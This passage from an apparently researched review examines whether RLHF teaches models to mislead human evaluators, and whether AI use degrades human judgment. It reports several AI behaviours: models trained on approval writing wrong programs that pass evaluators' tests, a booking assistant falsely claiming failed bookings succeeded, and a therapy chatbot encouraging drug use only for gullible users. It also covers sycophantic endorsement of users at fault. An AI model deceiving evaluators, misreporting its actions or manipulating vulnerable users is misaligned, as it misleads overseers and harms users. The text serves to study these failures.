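In programming, the trained model's wrong programs often passed all three to five tests an evaluator wrote, while the earlier model's wrong programs typically failed the first test. This happened even when the trained model's program was further from correct. In one pair, the trained model's program passed 26.8 percent of the full set of tests and the earlier model's passed 58.3 percent, but only the earlier model's program failed the evaluator's tests.

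The trained model's programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled loops and conditions. Evaluators who couldn't follow the logic relied on running tests, the kind of check the reward had imitated. They also could no longer rely on obvious mistakes to identify wrong programs. In a problem about a cinema clerk giving change, the earlier program looked up the previous two customers' banknotes without checking that there were two previous customers, and an evaluator spotted this at once. The trained model's program avoided that mistake but was wrong for another reason, and it passed all five tests that the evaluator wrote.

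Wen and colleagues tried to detect the wrong programs automatically by training a classifier on the model's internal activity. A similar method had detected flawed code almost perfectly in a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it. Wen and colleagues' classifier did little better than guessing on the model trained with the two-test reward.

### The dispute over the reading task

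In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and argued that major bugs may account for a large part of these findings. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but object that this experiment doesn't show how strongly the incentive acts in ordinary RLHF.

The first problem was that the reward model never saw the story, so it could reward plausible arguments but couldn't verify the answer. The second was that the model in training saw only the first 482 tokens or so of the story, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to settle the questions, and it judged that about 86 to 88 percent did not. A model that sees so little of the story can still learn to argue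 better, but it can hardly learn to be right more often. When Chandna and colleagues ran the original code, the trained model gave the same letter, always A or always B, for about 98 percent of questions.

They then repaired the version that used the Chatbot Arena reward. They gave both models the whole story, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose to about 70 percent, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy hardly improved, but it no longer fell while the reward rose, which had happened with the original code. The missing text therefore explains much of the failure to improve, but the decline in accuracy must also have depended on the older model or the prompts, and the reruns don't show which.

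Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether people would catch more or fewer of the repaired model's remaining errors. They found that the code for the programming task cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the model to write dense programs. They did not retrain that model, but said they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect.

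Wen and colleagues replied that they had made the supervision flawed by design. They argued that hurried raters can't check a long article for every answer, so a reward model without the article imitates them. They added that popular training software often shortens texts, and that they never instructed the model to deceive or rewarded deception as such. Chandna and colleagues complained that the paper never mentioned that the article was missing, although an appendix table lists the reward model's inputs, and the article is not among them.

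The reply is only partly convincing. The evaluators in the study were hurried, but they had the passage and judged the untrained model's answers better than chance. A reward model without the passage corresponds to a rater who never opens it. Some raters probably work like that, but they are an extreme case. Shortening the story for the model in training is harder to defend, because it limits what the model can know and has nothing to do with the rater's haste. At most, it resembles someone asking the model a question it can't answer, without being able to check the answer it gives.

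Evaluators with time limits approved more of the wrong answers from the trained models, and no fault in the training code changes that measurement. But the reading task supports only a narrower explanation, that training made wrong answers more persuasive when the reward couldn't detect the truth and the model usually couldn't find it. How often commercial RLHF meets both conditions is unknown. The dispute weakens the programming result less, but the reward there was a pair of tests chosen to resemble human checking, so the result is indirect evidence about human approval.

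The rerun also shows why the number of errors matters. Suppose the repaired model's wrong answers fooled people as often as the original's did, 70.2 percent of the time. With 30 wrong answers in every 100, people would approve about 21. The untrained model gave about 50 wrong answers in every 100, and at its rate of 46.7 percent, people would approve about 23. Each of the repaired model's errors would be harder to catch than the untrained model's, but people would approve slightly fewer errors overall.

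### Harder errors without any reward for approval

In a more recent experiment, people caught fewer of a model's errors after training, even though the training rewarded correct answers, not approval. Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, trained a model that answers questions about images and sometimes describes things that aren't there. Ten people then judged 100 wrong descriptions from before the training and 100 from after it, without knowing which were which. They caught 70 percent of the errors from before training and 60 percent of those from after it.

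Selection is a likely reason. Pang and colleagues sorted their test questions by how easily people spotted the false claim in them, such as a clear sky in a picture full of clouds (easy) or a wooden boat when the boat's material is hard to make out (difficult). Training cut the model's mistakes by 58 percent on the easy questions and 36 percent on the difficult ones, so difficult cases made up a larger share of the remaining mistakes. These figures come from a separate test, so they don't prove that the same thing happened in the descriptions people judged. With only 100 descriptions per version, the ten-point fall could also be partly due to chance.

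The team also tried a reward that penalised wrong answers more heavily on questions people found difficult. People caught 77.2 percent of that model's errors, and the model was also more accurate than the one trained on correctness alone. So errors don't have to become harder to catch as a model improves. But the experiment does mean that a fall in the catch rate after RLHF can't be attributed to training for approval without a comparison model trained on something else. Wen and colleagues had such a comparison, and the smaller effect in that model is some of their best evidence.

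*Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared models before and after RLHF in a different way. After training, more than 80 percent of responses received the top rating, which the paper reports as a 48 percent increase. On a test set about marketplaces, four kinds of misleading language also became more common: empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with literally true statements). These results are consistent with the first link, but they don't measure how many wrong answers a careful person would reject.

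### Training on feedback from users

Carroll, who co-wrote the challenge to Wen and colleagues, also worked on an experiment with a different source of approval. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In each round, the model talked with the simulated users, they rated the conversations, and the researchers trained the model on the ratings.

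The starting model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had already been through safety training and almost always behaved well. Within a few rounds of further training, it was giving harmful answers. In one scenario, a user asked it to make a booking, such as a flight, and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another scenario, simulated users told a therapy chatbot about urges such as taking drugs and rewarded encouragement, so the model learned to encourage those urges.

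The researchers then made only a small share of the therapy users respond this way, while the others gave better ratings to sound advice. Even when just 2 percent of users were gullible, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged harmful behaviour in them, while treating everyone else properly. This happened even when the model was not told outright that a user was gullible.

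Harm of this kind is hard to notice because it is rare, and how convincing each answer is has little to do with it. If 2 percent of conversations are harmful, an auditor who reads 50 at random has a 36 percent chance of seeing no harmful ones. Standard tests for sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy) and toxic language often showed no change in the trained models, and showed none at all in the version with 2 percent gullible users.

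Attempts to prevent the harm sometimes made it subtler. When Williams and colleagues used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded but began talking users out of booking. Adding standard safety data, up to three quarters of the training data, improved the models' scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful advice.

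A model usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so training can only favour tricks that work on raters in general. Users, however, reveal a good deal about themselves in conversation, which lets the model tailor its answers to their weaknesses. They may also press thumbs-up long before bad advice has any consequences, and they have a personal stake in hearing what they hoped to hear. Williams and colleagues conclude that effects found with outside raters probably understate what would happen with users. Raters who hold their own conversations with the model are an exception, since they also reveal information about themselves.

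An important weakness of the simulation is that the researchers instructed the simulated users to be gullible. The experiment therefore shows what training does with such feedback, but not how many real people would give it. The researchers argue that a tiny minority is enough, which makes the assumption easier to accept. Training on user ratings also led to flattery in a real product, an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. But a company's training mixes many rewards, so ratings from vulnerable users may count for far less than in the simulation.

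### Raters who don't notice a swapped choice

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how dependable raters' preferences are by adapting a method from psychology in which experimenters secretly swap what a person chose for what they rejected. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. After some choices, they had to explain why they preferred the answer now on the screen, but four times per person this was the answer they had rejected.

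Participants didn't object to 91 percent of the 200 swaps. One person had chosen an answer that linked the name Lucifer to Venus as a morning star. After the swap, that person praised the other answer, which called Lucifer itself a planet, for its "specific and accurate information".

The 91 percent figure overstates how often people adopted the swapped answer as their own. Wu counted a swap as noticed only if the participant explicitly said that the answer was the wrong one. In 34.5 percent of cases, the explanation matched the answer the person had originally chosen, so some memory of the choice remained. Only 21 percent of explanations clearly drew on the swapped answer, and another 35.5 percent were too vague to trace to either. The page also showed only one answer, so participants couldn't compare the two. Because the swap came after the choice, an ordinary rating platform would have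 recorded the original click, and failing to notice the swap would not by itself put a wrong label into the training data.

A more direct sign of unreliability is that the participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that raters' inconsistency is biased in particular directions, so it won't simply average out. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 percent of prompts.

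Wu also tested how bad labels affect a reward model by flipping some of the labels in a dataset of 160,800 comparisons. Accuracy on held-out labels, the usual test, fell by only 0.9 points when 10 percent of labels were flipped and by 4.5 points at 30 percent. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers shrank much faster. Flipping about 16 percent of labels halved the gap in the smaller of two reward models, and flipping 33 percent halved it in the larger.

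It also mattered which labels were flipped. In the smaller model, flipping the 30 percent of comparisons with the clearest winners reversed 23 percent of its preferences, while flipping the closest 30 percent reversed 40 percent. This suggests that errors in judging answers that training has made persuasive could be especially damaging, because a good answer and a convincing wrong one make a close comparison.

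To see the effect on a model's output, Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and let each reward model pick its favourite. A reward model trained on clean labels then judged the picks. As the share of flipped labels in a reward model's training data grew, its picks got worse. At 50 percent they were no better than random, which was inevitable because flipping half the labels at random leaves no information in them. More usefully, Wu found that the reward model trained on those labels still gave its own picks higher scores as the number of candidates grew, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen steady progress. However, the clean judge had also learned from human preferences, so the test measured agreement with the original labels, not with ground truth.

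These findings show that raters are unreliable, but they don't show that raters are getting worse. People who agree with the labels 56 percent of the time today might have done the same before they ever used a chatbot. Training could exploit poor judgment even if that judgment were stable, which supports the first link, but the loop also requires that exposure to AI answers make judgment worse. Wu acknowledges that a study of people at one point in time can't address how their preferences drift as models change.

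The other experiments have the same gap. Wen and colleagues collected verdicts on a finished model but did not train a successor on them. If one person judged each program, their programmers each saw about 50 programs in less than eight hours of work, which is too little time for a practised skill to fade. Pang and colleagues also compared finished models. Williams and colleagues repeated the cycle of feedback and training, but their simulated users followed the same instructions in every round, so only the model could change.

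## Experiments on judgment and skill after working with AI

To find out whether AI answers change the people who use them, researchers have to hold the system fixed and measure the people, whereas experiments on training change the system and leave the evaluators as they were. Some researchers have looked for errors that people pick up from an AI, and others for skills that people fail to learn because an AI did the work.

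### Accepting wrong answers from a chatbot

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) studied "cognitive surrender", defined as adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. The paper distinguishes this from ordinary offloading, such as using a calculator, because the person gives up evaluating the answer as well as producing it. In three experiments, 1,372 participants answered questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short problems with tempting wrong answers. In the best-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents instead of the correct 5.

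Some participants worked alone, while others could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot answer some questions correctly and others wrongly. Those with access consulted it on more than half of the trials. In the first experiment, they were 25 points more accurate than people working alone when the chatbot was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even when their answers were wrong.

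*"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*, an Ars Technica article by Kyle Orland, reports that across all three experiments, participants accepted faulty AI reasoning 73.2 percent of the time and overruled it 19.7 percent of the time. However, some of the people who accepted a wrong answer would have got the question wrong alone.

If both effects stayed the same size, people would gain on average from any chatbot that was right more than 37.5 percent of the time, because 25 × 0.375 equals 15 × 0.625. Deferring to the chatbot can therefore be sensible for someone who only wants right answers, but it is a poor policy for an evaluator, whose job is to find wrong answers.

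The second experiment added time pressure, and the third paid people for each correct answer and gave them feedback. Both changes affected how well people did overall, but people still did worse with a faulty chatbot. Shaw and Nave suggest that pay and feedback may weaken the effect without removing it. People who trusted AI more, enjoyed effortful thinking less or scored lower on fluid intelligence were more likely to go along with the chatbot.

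The comparison with people who had no chatbot shows that bad advice did harm while it was available. It doesn't show that anyone reasoned worse afterwards, because that would require testing the chatbot's users without it.

### Errors that remain after the AI has gone

In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023), participants looked at images of invented tissue samples made up of dark and light cells and decided whether each sample showed an invented disease. For half of the participants, a sample was positive if most of its cells were dark, and for the other half, if most were light. Some participants also saw a recommendation from a supposed AI above each image. The recommendations were right for 50 of the 60 samples but wrong for every sample with a 40–60 mix of cells.

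In the first experiment, with 169 psychology students, the group with the AI misclassified an average of 2.2 of those ten samples, compared with 0.7 in the group without it. This is a moderate difference of 0.59 standard deviations (Cohen's d). Both groups made almost no errors on the other kinds of sample.

The second and third experiments each recruited about 200 people online and included a phase without the AI. The table lists the error rates on the 40–60 samples.

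| Experiment and group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Second experiment, AI and then no AI | 35% | 18% |
| Second experiment, no AI in either phase | 6% | 5% |
| Third experiment, AI and then no AI | 37% | 33% |
| Third experiment, no AI and then AI | 7% | 37% |

People who had worked with the AI kept making its error after they stopped using it, at several times the normal rate. In the second experiment, they also judged samples they hadn't seen before, which had equal numbers of dark and light cells and so had no right answer. On average, they classified 2.9 out of five of these samples in the direction of the AI's bias, compared with 2.2 in the group that had never used it.

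Vicente and Matute offer two explanations. Participants may have stopped looking carefully while the AI was there and taken time to start again, or they may have learned a new rule from it. The drop from 35 to 18 percent fits the first explanation. The answers on the evenly mixed samples fit the second, as does the error rate in the third experiment, which barely fell.

Participants who had used the AI seem mainly to have changed their threshold for classifying samples, not lost the ability to tell the proportions apart. They did no worse than the others on the 60–40 samples, the mirror image of the difficult ones. In the second phase of the second experiment, they misclassified 2 percent of these, compared with 3 percent in the other group. If they had lost that ability, they should have made more errors on both kinds of sample. Group averages can't settle this, though, because individuals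 varied widely.

The last row of the table matters for experienced evaluators. Doing the task alone first did not protect people from the AI's bad advice, although Vicente and Matute had expected it to. Participants had just shown that they could do the task, but their error rate rose from 7 to 37 percent as soon as the recommendations appeared. Noticing the AI's mistakes did not reliably protect them either, since about 81 percent of participants in that experiment said they had spotted some.

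A later paper, *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, points out that participants could easily have avoided relying on the AI, because they performed well unaided and its errors were noticeable. This makes their deference more striking, but it also makes the task less like real evaluation. Someone checking a program or a long argument often can't tell whether it is correct just by looking, and has more reason to rely on the AI.

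Vicente and Matute write that the influence can last "in the long term", but the phase without the AI took place in the same session and had 25 samples in one experiment and 40 in the other. The inherited error might have disappeared within a day. Nobody told the participants which of their answers were wrong, so they had little information to help them correct the error.

### From people's errors to an AI's and back

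In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024), Glickman and Sharot built a loop in which an AI learned from one group of people and then influenced another. Their experiments had 1,401 participants in total.

In the first experiment, 50 people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second each and said whether the faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but participants answered "more sad" 53 percent of the time. The researchers then trained a neural network on the participants' 5,000 answers. The network labeled new faces "more sad" 65 percent of the time, increasing the bias from 3 percentage points to 15.

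The network exaggerated the bias because the answers were noisy. Glickman and Sharot also trained it on answers that had nothing to do with the faces, and 53 percent of those answers were "more sad". The network couldn't learn anything useful from the faces, so its best strategy was to answer "more sad" every time, and it did. When they instead used correct answers and switched 3 percent of them to "more sad", the bias stayed at 3 points. The participants' real answers, which were right 63 percent of the time, lay between these extremes.

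Wu's experiment with swapped choices showed that preference labels are noisy too. The final stage of RLHF can likewise turn a small bias in the labels into a large one in the outputs.

Next, 50 new people did the task with the biased network. They first completed 150 trials alone, and by the end of these they answered "more sad" about half the time. In each of the next 300 trials, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could then change their own. When the network disagreed with them, they switched 33 percent of the time. Glickman and Sharot were more interested in the first answers, which people gave before seeing the network's answer for that trial. Over six blocks of trials, these first answers drifted towards the network's bias.

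The researchers repeated the procedure with answers from other people in place of the network's, and with false labels on both sources.

| Whose answers participants saw | What the researchers told them | "More sad" in the first block | "More sad" in the last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 50.7% | 61.4% |
| AI | Another person | 50.5% | 55.3% |
| Other people | AI | 49.0% | 54.6% |
| Other people | Another person | No significant change | No significant change |

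Both the AI's answers and the belief that they came from an AI contributed to the drift. The network was more biased than people and more consistent, which makes a bias easier to learn.

One trip round this loop enlarged the bias. The original participants leaned 3 points towards "more sad", the network 15 points, and the new participants about 11 points by their last block. The new participants' final bias was nearly four times that of the original participants. Averaged over all six blocks, it was about twice as large. The network learned to imitate people's answers, and nobody approved or rejected anything it produced, so neither ratio is the loop gain $g$ of an approval loop. Glickman and Sharot didn't train a second network on the new participants' answers, so the experiment can't show whether the bias would have kept growing.

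A rise in "more sad" answers is also weak evidence of lost ability. Suppose the new participants could tell sad groups from happy ones as well as the original 50, who were right 63 percent of the time, and only their threshold for answering "more sad" moved. If they gave that answer 61 percent of the time, they would be right on about 74 percent of the sad groups and 51 percent of the happy ones. Their overall accuracy would drop by less than one point, so an auditor who looked only at that figure would hardly notice that they had become much worse at judging happy groups.

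### What an accurate AI did

In a second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of a cloud of moving dots was travelling to the right. They worked with three simple algorithms in turn, for 30 trials each. One always gave the correct percentage, another overestimated by about 25 points on average, and the third made errors of the same average size but in no consistent direction. Participants gave their own estimate before seeing the algorithm's, so they couldn't copy it.

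After working with the biased algorithm, people's estimates were about 2 points further to the right than the ones they had made alone. In a follow-up, 50 people worked only with the biased algorithm for five blocks, and their average bias was 5 points. With the accurate algorithm, people's average error fell from 15.0 points to 13.5, and in a separate follow-up with 50 people it fell by 3.6 points. People improved more with the accurate algorithm than with the randomly wrong one, so practice alone doesn't explain the improvement.

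The accurate algorithm effectively showed people the right answer after every trial, which is a standard way to teach a skill. Working with AI can therefore improve unaided judgment when the AI is right and the person makes an attempt first. But participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them most, although the biased one had influenced them just as much.

The random errors produced no bias in people's estimates, which suggests that a consistent error harms a person's judgment more than random errors of the same size. Selection for approval leaves the kinds of errors that evaluators miss, so an evaluator who then works with the system might keep encountering the same mistakes among mostly correct answers, as did the participants whose tissue-sample AI was right five times out of six. This is an inference, because no experiment has exposed people to the errors that remain after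 approval training and then tested them without the AI.

Glickman and Sharot also tested a commercial image generator, Stable Diffusion. When asked for pictures of a financial manager, it produced White men 85 percent of the time. After seeing these pictures, people picked a White man from a row of six faces as the probable financial manager 38 percent of the time, up from 32 percent before. A comparison group that saw abstract patterns instead showed no such rise. Participants were tested straight after seeing the pictures, and the researchers say it is unknown whether any of the biases they found would last.

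### Advice that people rate highly

None of these AIs was built to please anyone. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) addressed the question much more directly in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They varied how far an AI took the user's side, then measured the user's judgment and opinion of the AI.

They first checked how common such flattery is. Across 11 leading models, AI endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49 percent more often than people did. They also collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, all from writers the community had judged to be at fault. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51 percent of these cases.

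Two experiments with 1,605 people used four dilemmas adapted from the forum. Participants imagined being the person at fault and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or agreed with the community. In a third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers set the chatbot to be either sycophantic or not, and checked that the sycophantic version endorsed users about as often as commercial systems did.

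| Experiment | Belief in being right, compared with the non-sycophantic version | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, warm or machine-like tone | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dilemma, described as from an AI or a person | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 25% higher | 10% lower |

In an earlier version of the paper, which covers the first and third of these experiments, Cheng and colleagues (2025) report that participants in both rated the quality of the sycophantic replies about 9 percent higher. They also trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more inclined to use it again. A developer who trained on those ratings would therefore get more of the replies that moved people away from the community's verdict.

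The wording of the replies mattered less than their message. A warm, human-sounding reply affected people's judgment no more than a neutral, machine-like one, so making a sycophantic chatbot sound less friendly would probably not solve the problem. Telling people that the reply came from an AI didn't weaken its influence. People who thought the adviser was objective were influenced more.

These experiments come closest to isolating the effect of content that wins approval, because Cheng and colleagues assigned it at random and recorded the ratings, but they do not test the full claim. The researchers chose the sycophantic behaviour rather than producing it by training on approval. Participants judged their own conduct, and someone who is too easy on herself may still be good at spotting a bug or a false citation. The live chats had no community verdict for comparison, so participants who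 became surer they were right may sometimes have been right.

The experiment also compared a flattering adviser only with a critical one, so it cannot show how much of the gap between the two groups came from flattery raising people's opinion of themselves and how much from criticism lowering it. A third group with no advice would separate the two effects. The ratings have a similar limit, since each person rated only one kind of reply. People who saw a flattering and a candid reply side by side, as paid raters often do, might prefer the candid one.

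### Better practice and worse exams

The other experiments test skill. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with nearly 1,000 high-school pupils practising mathematics. One group had no AI, another had an open chatbot that answered whatever they asked, and the third had a guided tutor designed to give hints rather than simply hand over solutions. All the pupils then took an exam without AI.

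During practice, pupils with the open chatbot scored 48 percent higher than those without AI, and pupils with the guided tutor scored 127 percent higher. On the exam, the open-chatbot group scored 17 percent lower than the group without AI. The guided-tutor group did no worse than the group without AI.

A company that judged the open chatbot by pupils' practice scores would have considered it a success and missed the harm it did. But pupils who used the tutor scored even higher in practice and suffered no measurable harm, so in this case a company choosing between the two by practice scores would have picked the safer product. Pupils' approval might have favoured either one, since pupils who want to finish their homework may prefer the chatbot that gives the answer, while those who can see their practice scores may prefer the tutor.

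The exam result is among the stronger pieces of evidence that an AI can leave people less able to work alone, because the trial was large and the pupils took the exam without AI. But they were learning new material, so the result shows that they did worse than classmates who practised without AI, not that they lost an ability they once had. The exam also tested their ability to solve problems, not to find mistakes in someone else's solutions.

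### Programmers learning a new library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested something closer to an evaluator's work. The participants were 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a package of ready-made code for writing programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half of them could use an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a full solution on request. All of them then took a quiz without AI on debugging, reading code and the ideas behind Trio.

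In its summary of the study, Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, gives average scores of 50 percent for the AI group and 67 percent for the group without AI. The paper reports a gap of 4.15 marks out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. Either way, the difference is large, at 0.74 standard deviations. The estimate is imprecise because each group had only 26 people. By a standard calculation, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations.

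The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Everyone with AI completed the second task, while four people without AI ran out of time on it. The group without AI still knew more about the library afterwards.

The largest gap was on the debugging questions, which asked people to find and diagnose errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors and had to resolve them alone. The smallest gap was on reading code, which both groups had done during the task. If this pattern is real, the skill that suffers most is the one a code reviewer needs. But the researchers had not planned to compare types of question, and the study had few participants and only 14 questions, so the pattern should be treated as a hypothesis for another study to test.

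People without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience, from those with one to three years of coding to those with more than seven, so experience did not clearly protect AI users from lower scores. This agrees with Greengrass's doubts about seniority as a guide.

### Differences by style of use

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI group into six styles of use.

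| How participants used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Started with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
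| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |

The 12 people in the first three rows scored an average of 33 percent, and the 12 in the last three averaged 69 percent, about the same as the programmers without AI. The lowest scores came from people who relied on the assistant to check their work. They sent between five and 15 requests each and took longer than anyone else, but the assistant did the part of the work that would have taught them to find errors.

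Anthropic acknowledges that this part of the analysis doesn't establish cause, so it doesn't show that asking for explanations prevents the loss. The groups are tiny, and participants chose their own style. Programmers who were curious about the library, or who already understood similar ones, may have asked better questions and would have scored well anyway. A trial could test this by assigning styles at random. Bastani and colleagues did something similar when they assigned pupils to a chatbot or a guided tutor, and their result makes it more plausible that the way people use AI affects what they learn.

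Shen and Tamkin cite two other studies that found no lasting benefit and, by Shen and Tamkin's description, no loss. Wu and colleagues gave people AI help with office writing, such as performance reviews and welcome emails. Their work improved, but the improvement disappeared when they wrote the next piece alone. Wiles and colleagues found the same with consultants who used AI for data science, and compared the AI to an exoskeleton, which leaves its wearer no weaker after it comes off. If an hour with AI usually caused a lasting loss of judgment, studies like these should have found it, unless their measures were too coarse.

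### Where approval enters

Almost none of these experiments varied how strongly a developer had optimized an AI for approval. The advice on tissue samples and the estimates of moving dots were scripted. Shaw and Nave controlled whether the chatbot was right, not how pleasing it was. Shen and Tamkin used GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback, but no group used a version without this training. The lower quiz scores could therefore be an effect of any assistant that writes working code, including one trained without human feedback.

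Cheng and colleagues varied sycophancy and measured how it changed people's view of a quarrel, not their ability to judge answers. Wen and colleagues varied whether a model was trained for approval, but measured only how well people judged the resulting answers. A study could combine the two designs by giving people a few sessions with answers from one of Wen and colleagues' models, either before or after its approval training, and then testing everyone on the same new set of right and wrong answers from a different source.

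Bastani and colleagues' trial suggests that such a comparison would be worth making. Pupils who used an open chatbot did worse on the exam, but similar pupils who used another AI product for the same work did not, so AI use alone can't explain the harm. The most likely cause is the open chatbot's readiness to give answers. Training for approval may favour that readiness, since people often like getting what they asked for, but the trial recorded only exam marks, not which product a rater would have chosen.

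### Learning a skill and keeping one

The skill experiments tested never-skilling, or failing to learn a skill because of AI use. Evaluators who learned their trade before AI would instead be at risk of deskilling, or losing a skill they already have, which an hour-long trial can't produce. Evidence about already skilled people comes mainly from field studies, such as studies of doctors who perform colonoscopies with AI assistance.

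Never-skilling still affects the loop, but more slowly. A company that hires young programmers to rate code will be hiring people who learned with an AI assistant. If they never became good at debugging, they will judge code less well than the people they replace, even though no one has lost a skill. It is unclear whether the shortfall after one lesson persists, because the programmers in the trial took their quiz minutes after the task. A week of ordinary work with Trio might have closed the gap or widened it.

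Longer trials face the problem of keeping the comparison group from using AI, which Shen and Tamkin met even in their pilot studies. On their first recruitment platform, 35 percent of the group assigned to work without AI used it anyway, pasting in the instructions and copying out the results. About 25 percent still did so after more explicit warnings. The researchers solved the problem by moving to another platform and checking screen recordings of every session. That is feasible for an hour, but a study of deskilling would have to keep its comparison group away from AI for months, while the participants went on doing jobs in which their colleagues used it every day.

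## Raters who use AI help and AI judges that replace raters

Paid raters face the same temptation to use a forbidden chatbot as Shen and Tamkin's participants, often with better reason.

RLHF relies on the idea that judging an answer is easier than writing one. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, a study from OpenAI, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) expected this to fail as models improved, because even experienced experts would be unable to judge the outputs reliably. The code reviewers in their study had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on a program, but some clearly lacked knowledge they needed, such as how a particular library works. Other raters may have much less time. In an interview excerpted in Casilli's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025), a rater of Google's AI products describes pressure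 to complete dozens of tasks a day, each within ten minutes.

A rater who asks an AI for help may learn about a bug or false claim that she missed and can now check. But she may get a fluent account of why the answer is good, which is no easier to check than the answer itself. This is more likely when the assistant is the model that wrote the answer, or a similar one, since it may repeat the same mistakes. If she accepts the account, her verdict only repeats the model's assessment, but the developer records it as human approval.

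### How many raters use AI

In an early study, *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to summarise abstracts. They used keystrokes and a text classifier to estimate that 33 to 46 percent of the workers had used a language model. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) cites a later experiment by Veselovsky and others in which up to 24 percent of people used one even after being asked not to.

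Newer figures depend heavily on where researchers recruit. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) reports a July and August 2025 survey of 250 people about drones and privacy that recorded what they copied and pasted. In the basic version of the survey, the researchers suspected 8 percent of participants on Prolific, a platform popular with academics, of using AI, compared with 83.7 percent on Mechanical Turk. They could not confirm this, and about 41 percent of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, so some may have been working together. Across the survey, only 67 percent of suspected AI users answered a simple comprehension question correctly, compared with 91 percent of the others, so a polished written answer did not show that someone had read the survey carefully.

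*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed researchers. Of 100 who had collected written responses from crowdworkers, 44 reported seeing AI-generated responses, and 58 had run such studies to evaluate AI outputs. The two groups may overlap, but the survey doesn't show how often AI use affected those evaluations.

All these figures are about writing, which leaves traces such as pasted text and a recognisable style. A rater who asks a chatbot which of two answers is better, then clicks on one, leaves much less evidence. The figures can't be applied directly to RLHF raters, although Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that many of those raters are also crowdworkers or contractors.

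Journalists have reported that some people who train commercial models use AI to do the work. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, spoke to contractors who said that colleagues had lost their jobs for it. Under internal rules, contractors who reviewed others' work could not use even Grammarly, and they were told not to use AI-detection software because it was unreliable. HuffPost Greece's *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which relays interviews from New Scientist, describes a worker called "Carol" who, afraid of losing her income, began using AI to check that her work followed the guidelines. Later, she found it easier to put everything through a language model.

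These interviews show that some paid trainers use AI, but not how many. They also don't show that AI makes the labels worse. One contractor told Cox about sometimes choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one, and using a chatbot would probably produce better labels than that.

### An AI critic that found bugs and invented others

Developers can also give raters AI help openly. McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to point out errors in code written by ChatGPT. CriticGPT also learned from human ratings, so it might have learned to write criticism that merely sounded good. To reduce this risk, the researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into the code, describe them, and then rank several critiques of it. Contractors could easily see whether a critique mentioned the bug they had planted, even if they could never have found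 it themselves. When contractors ranked critiques of unaltered code, they agreed less with each other, and the critics trained on those rankings were worse.

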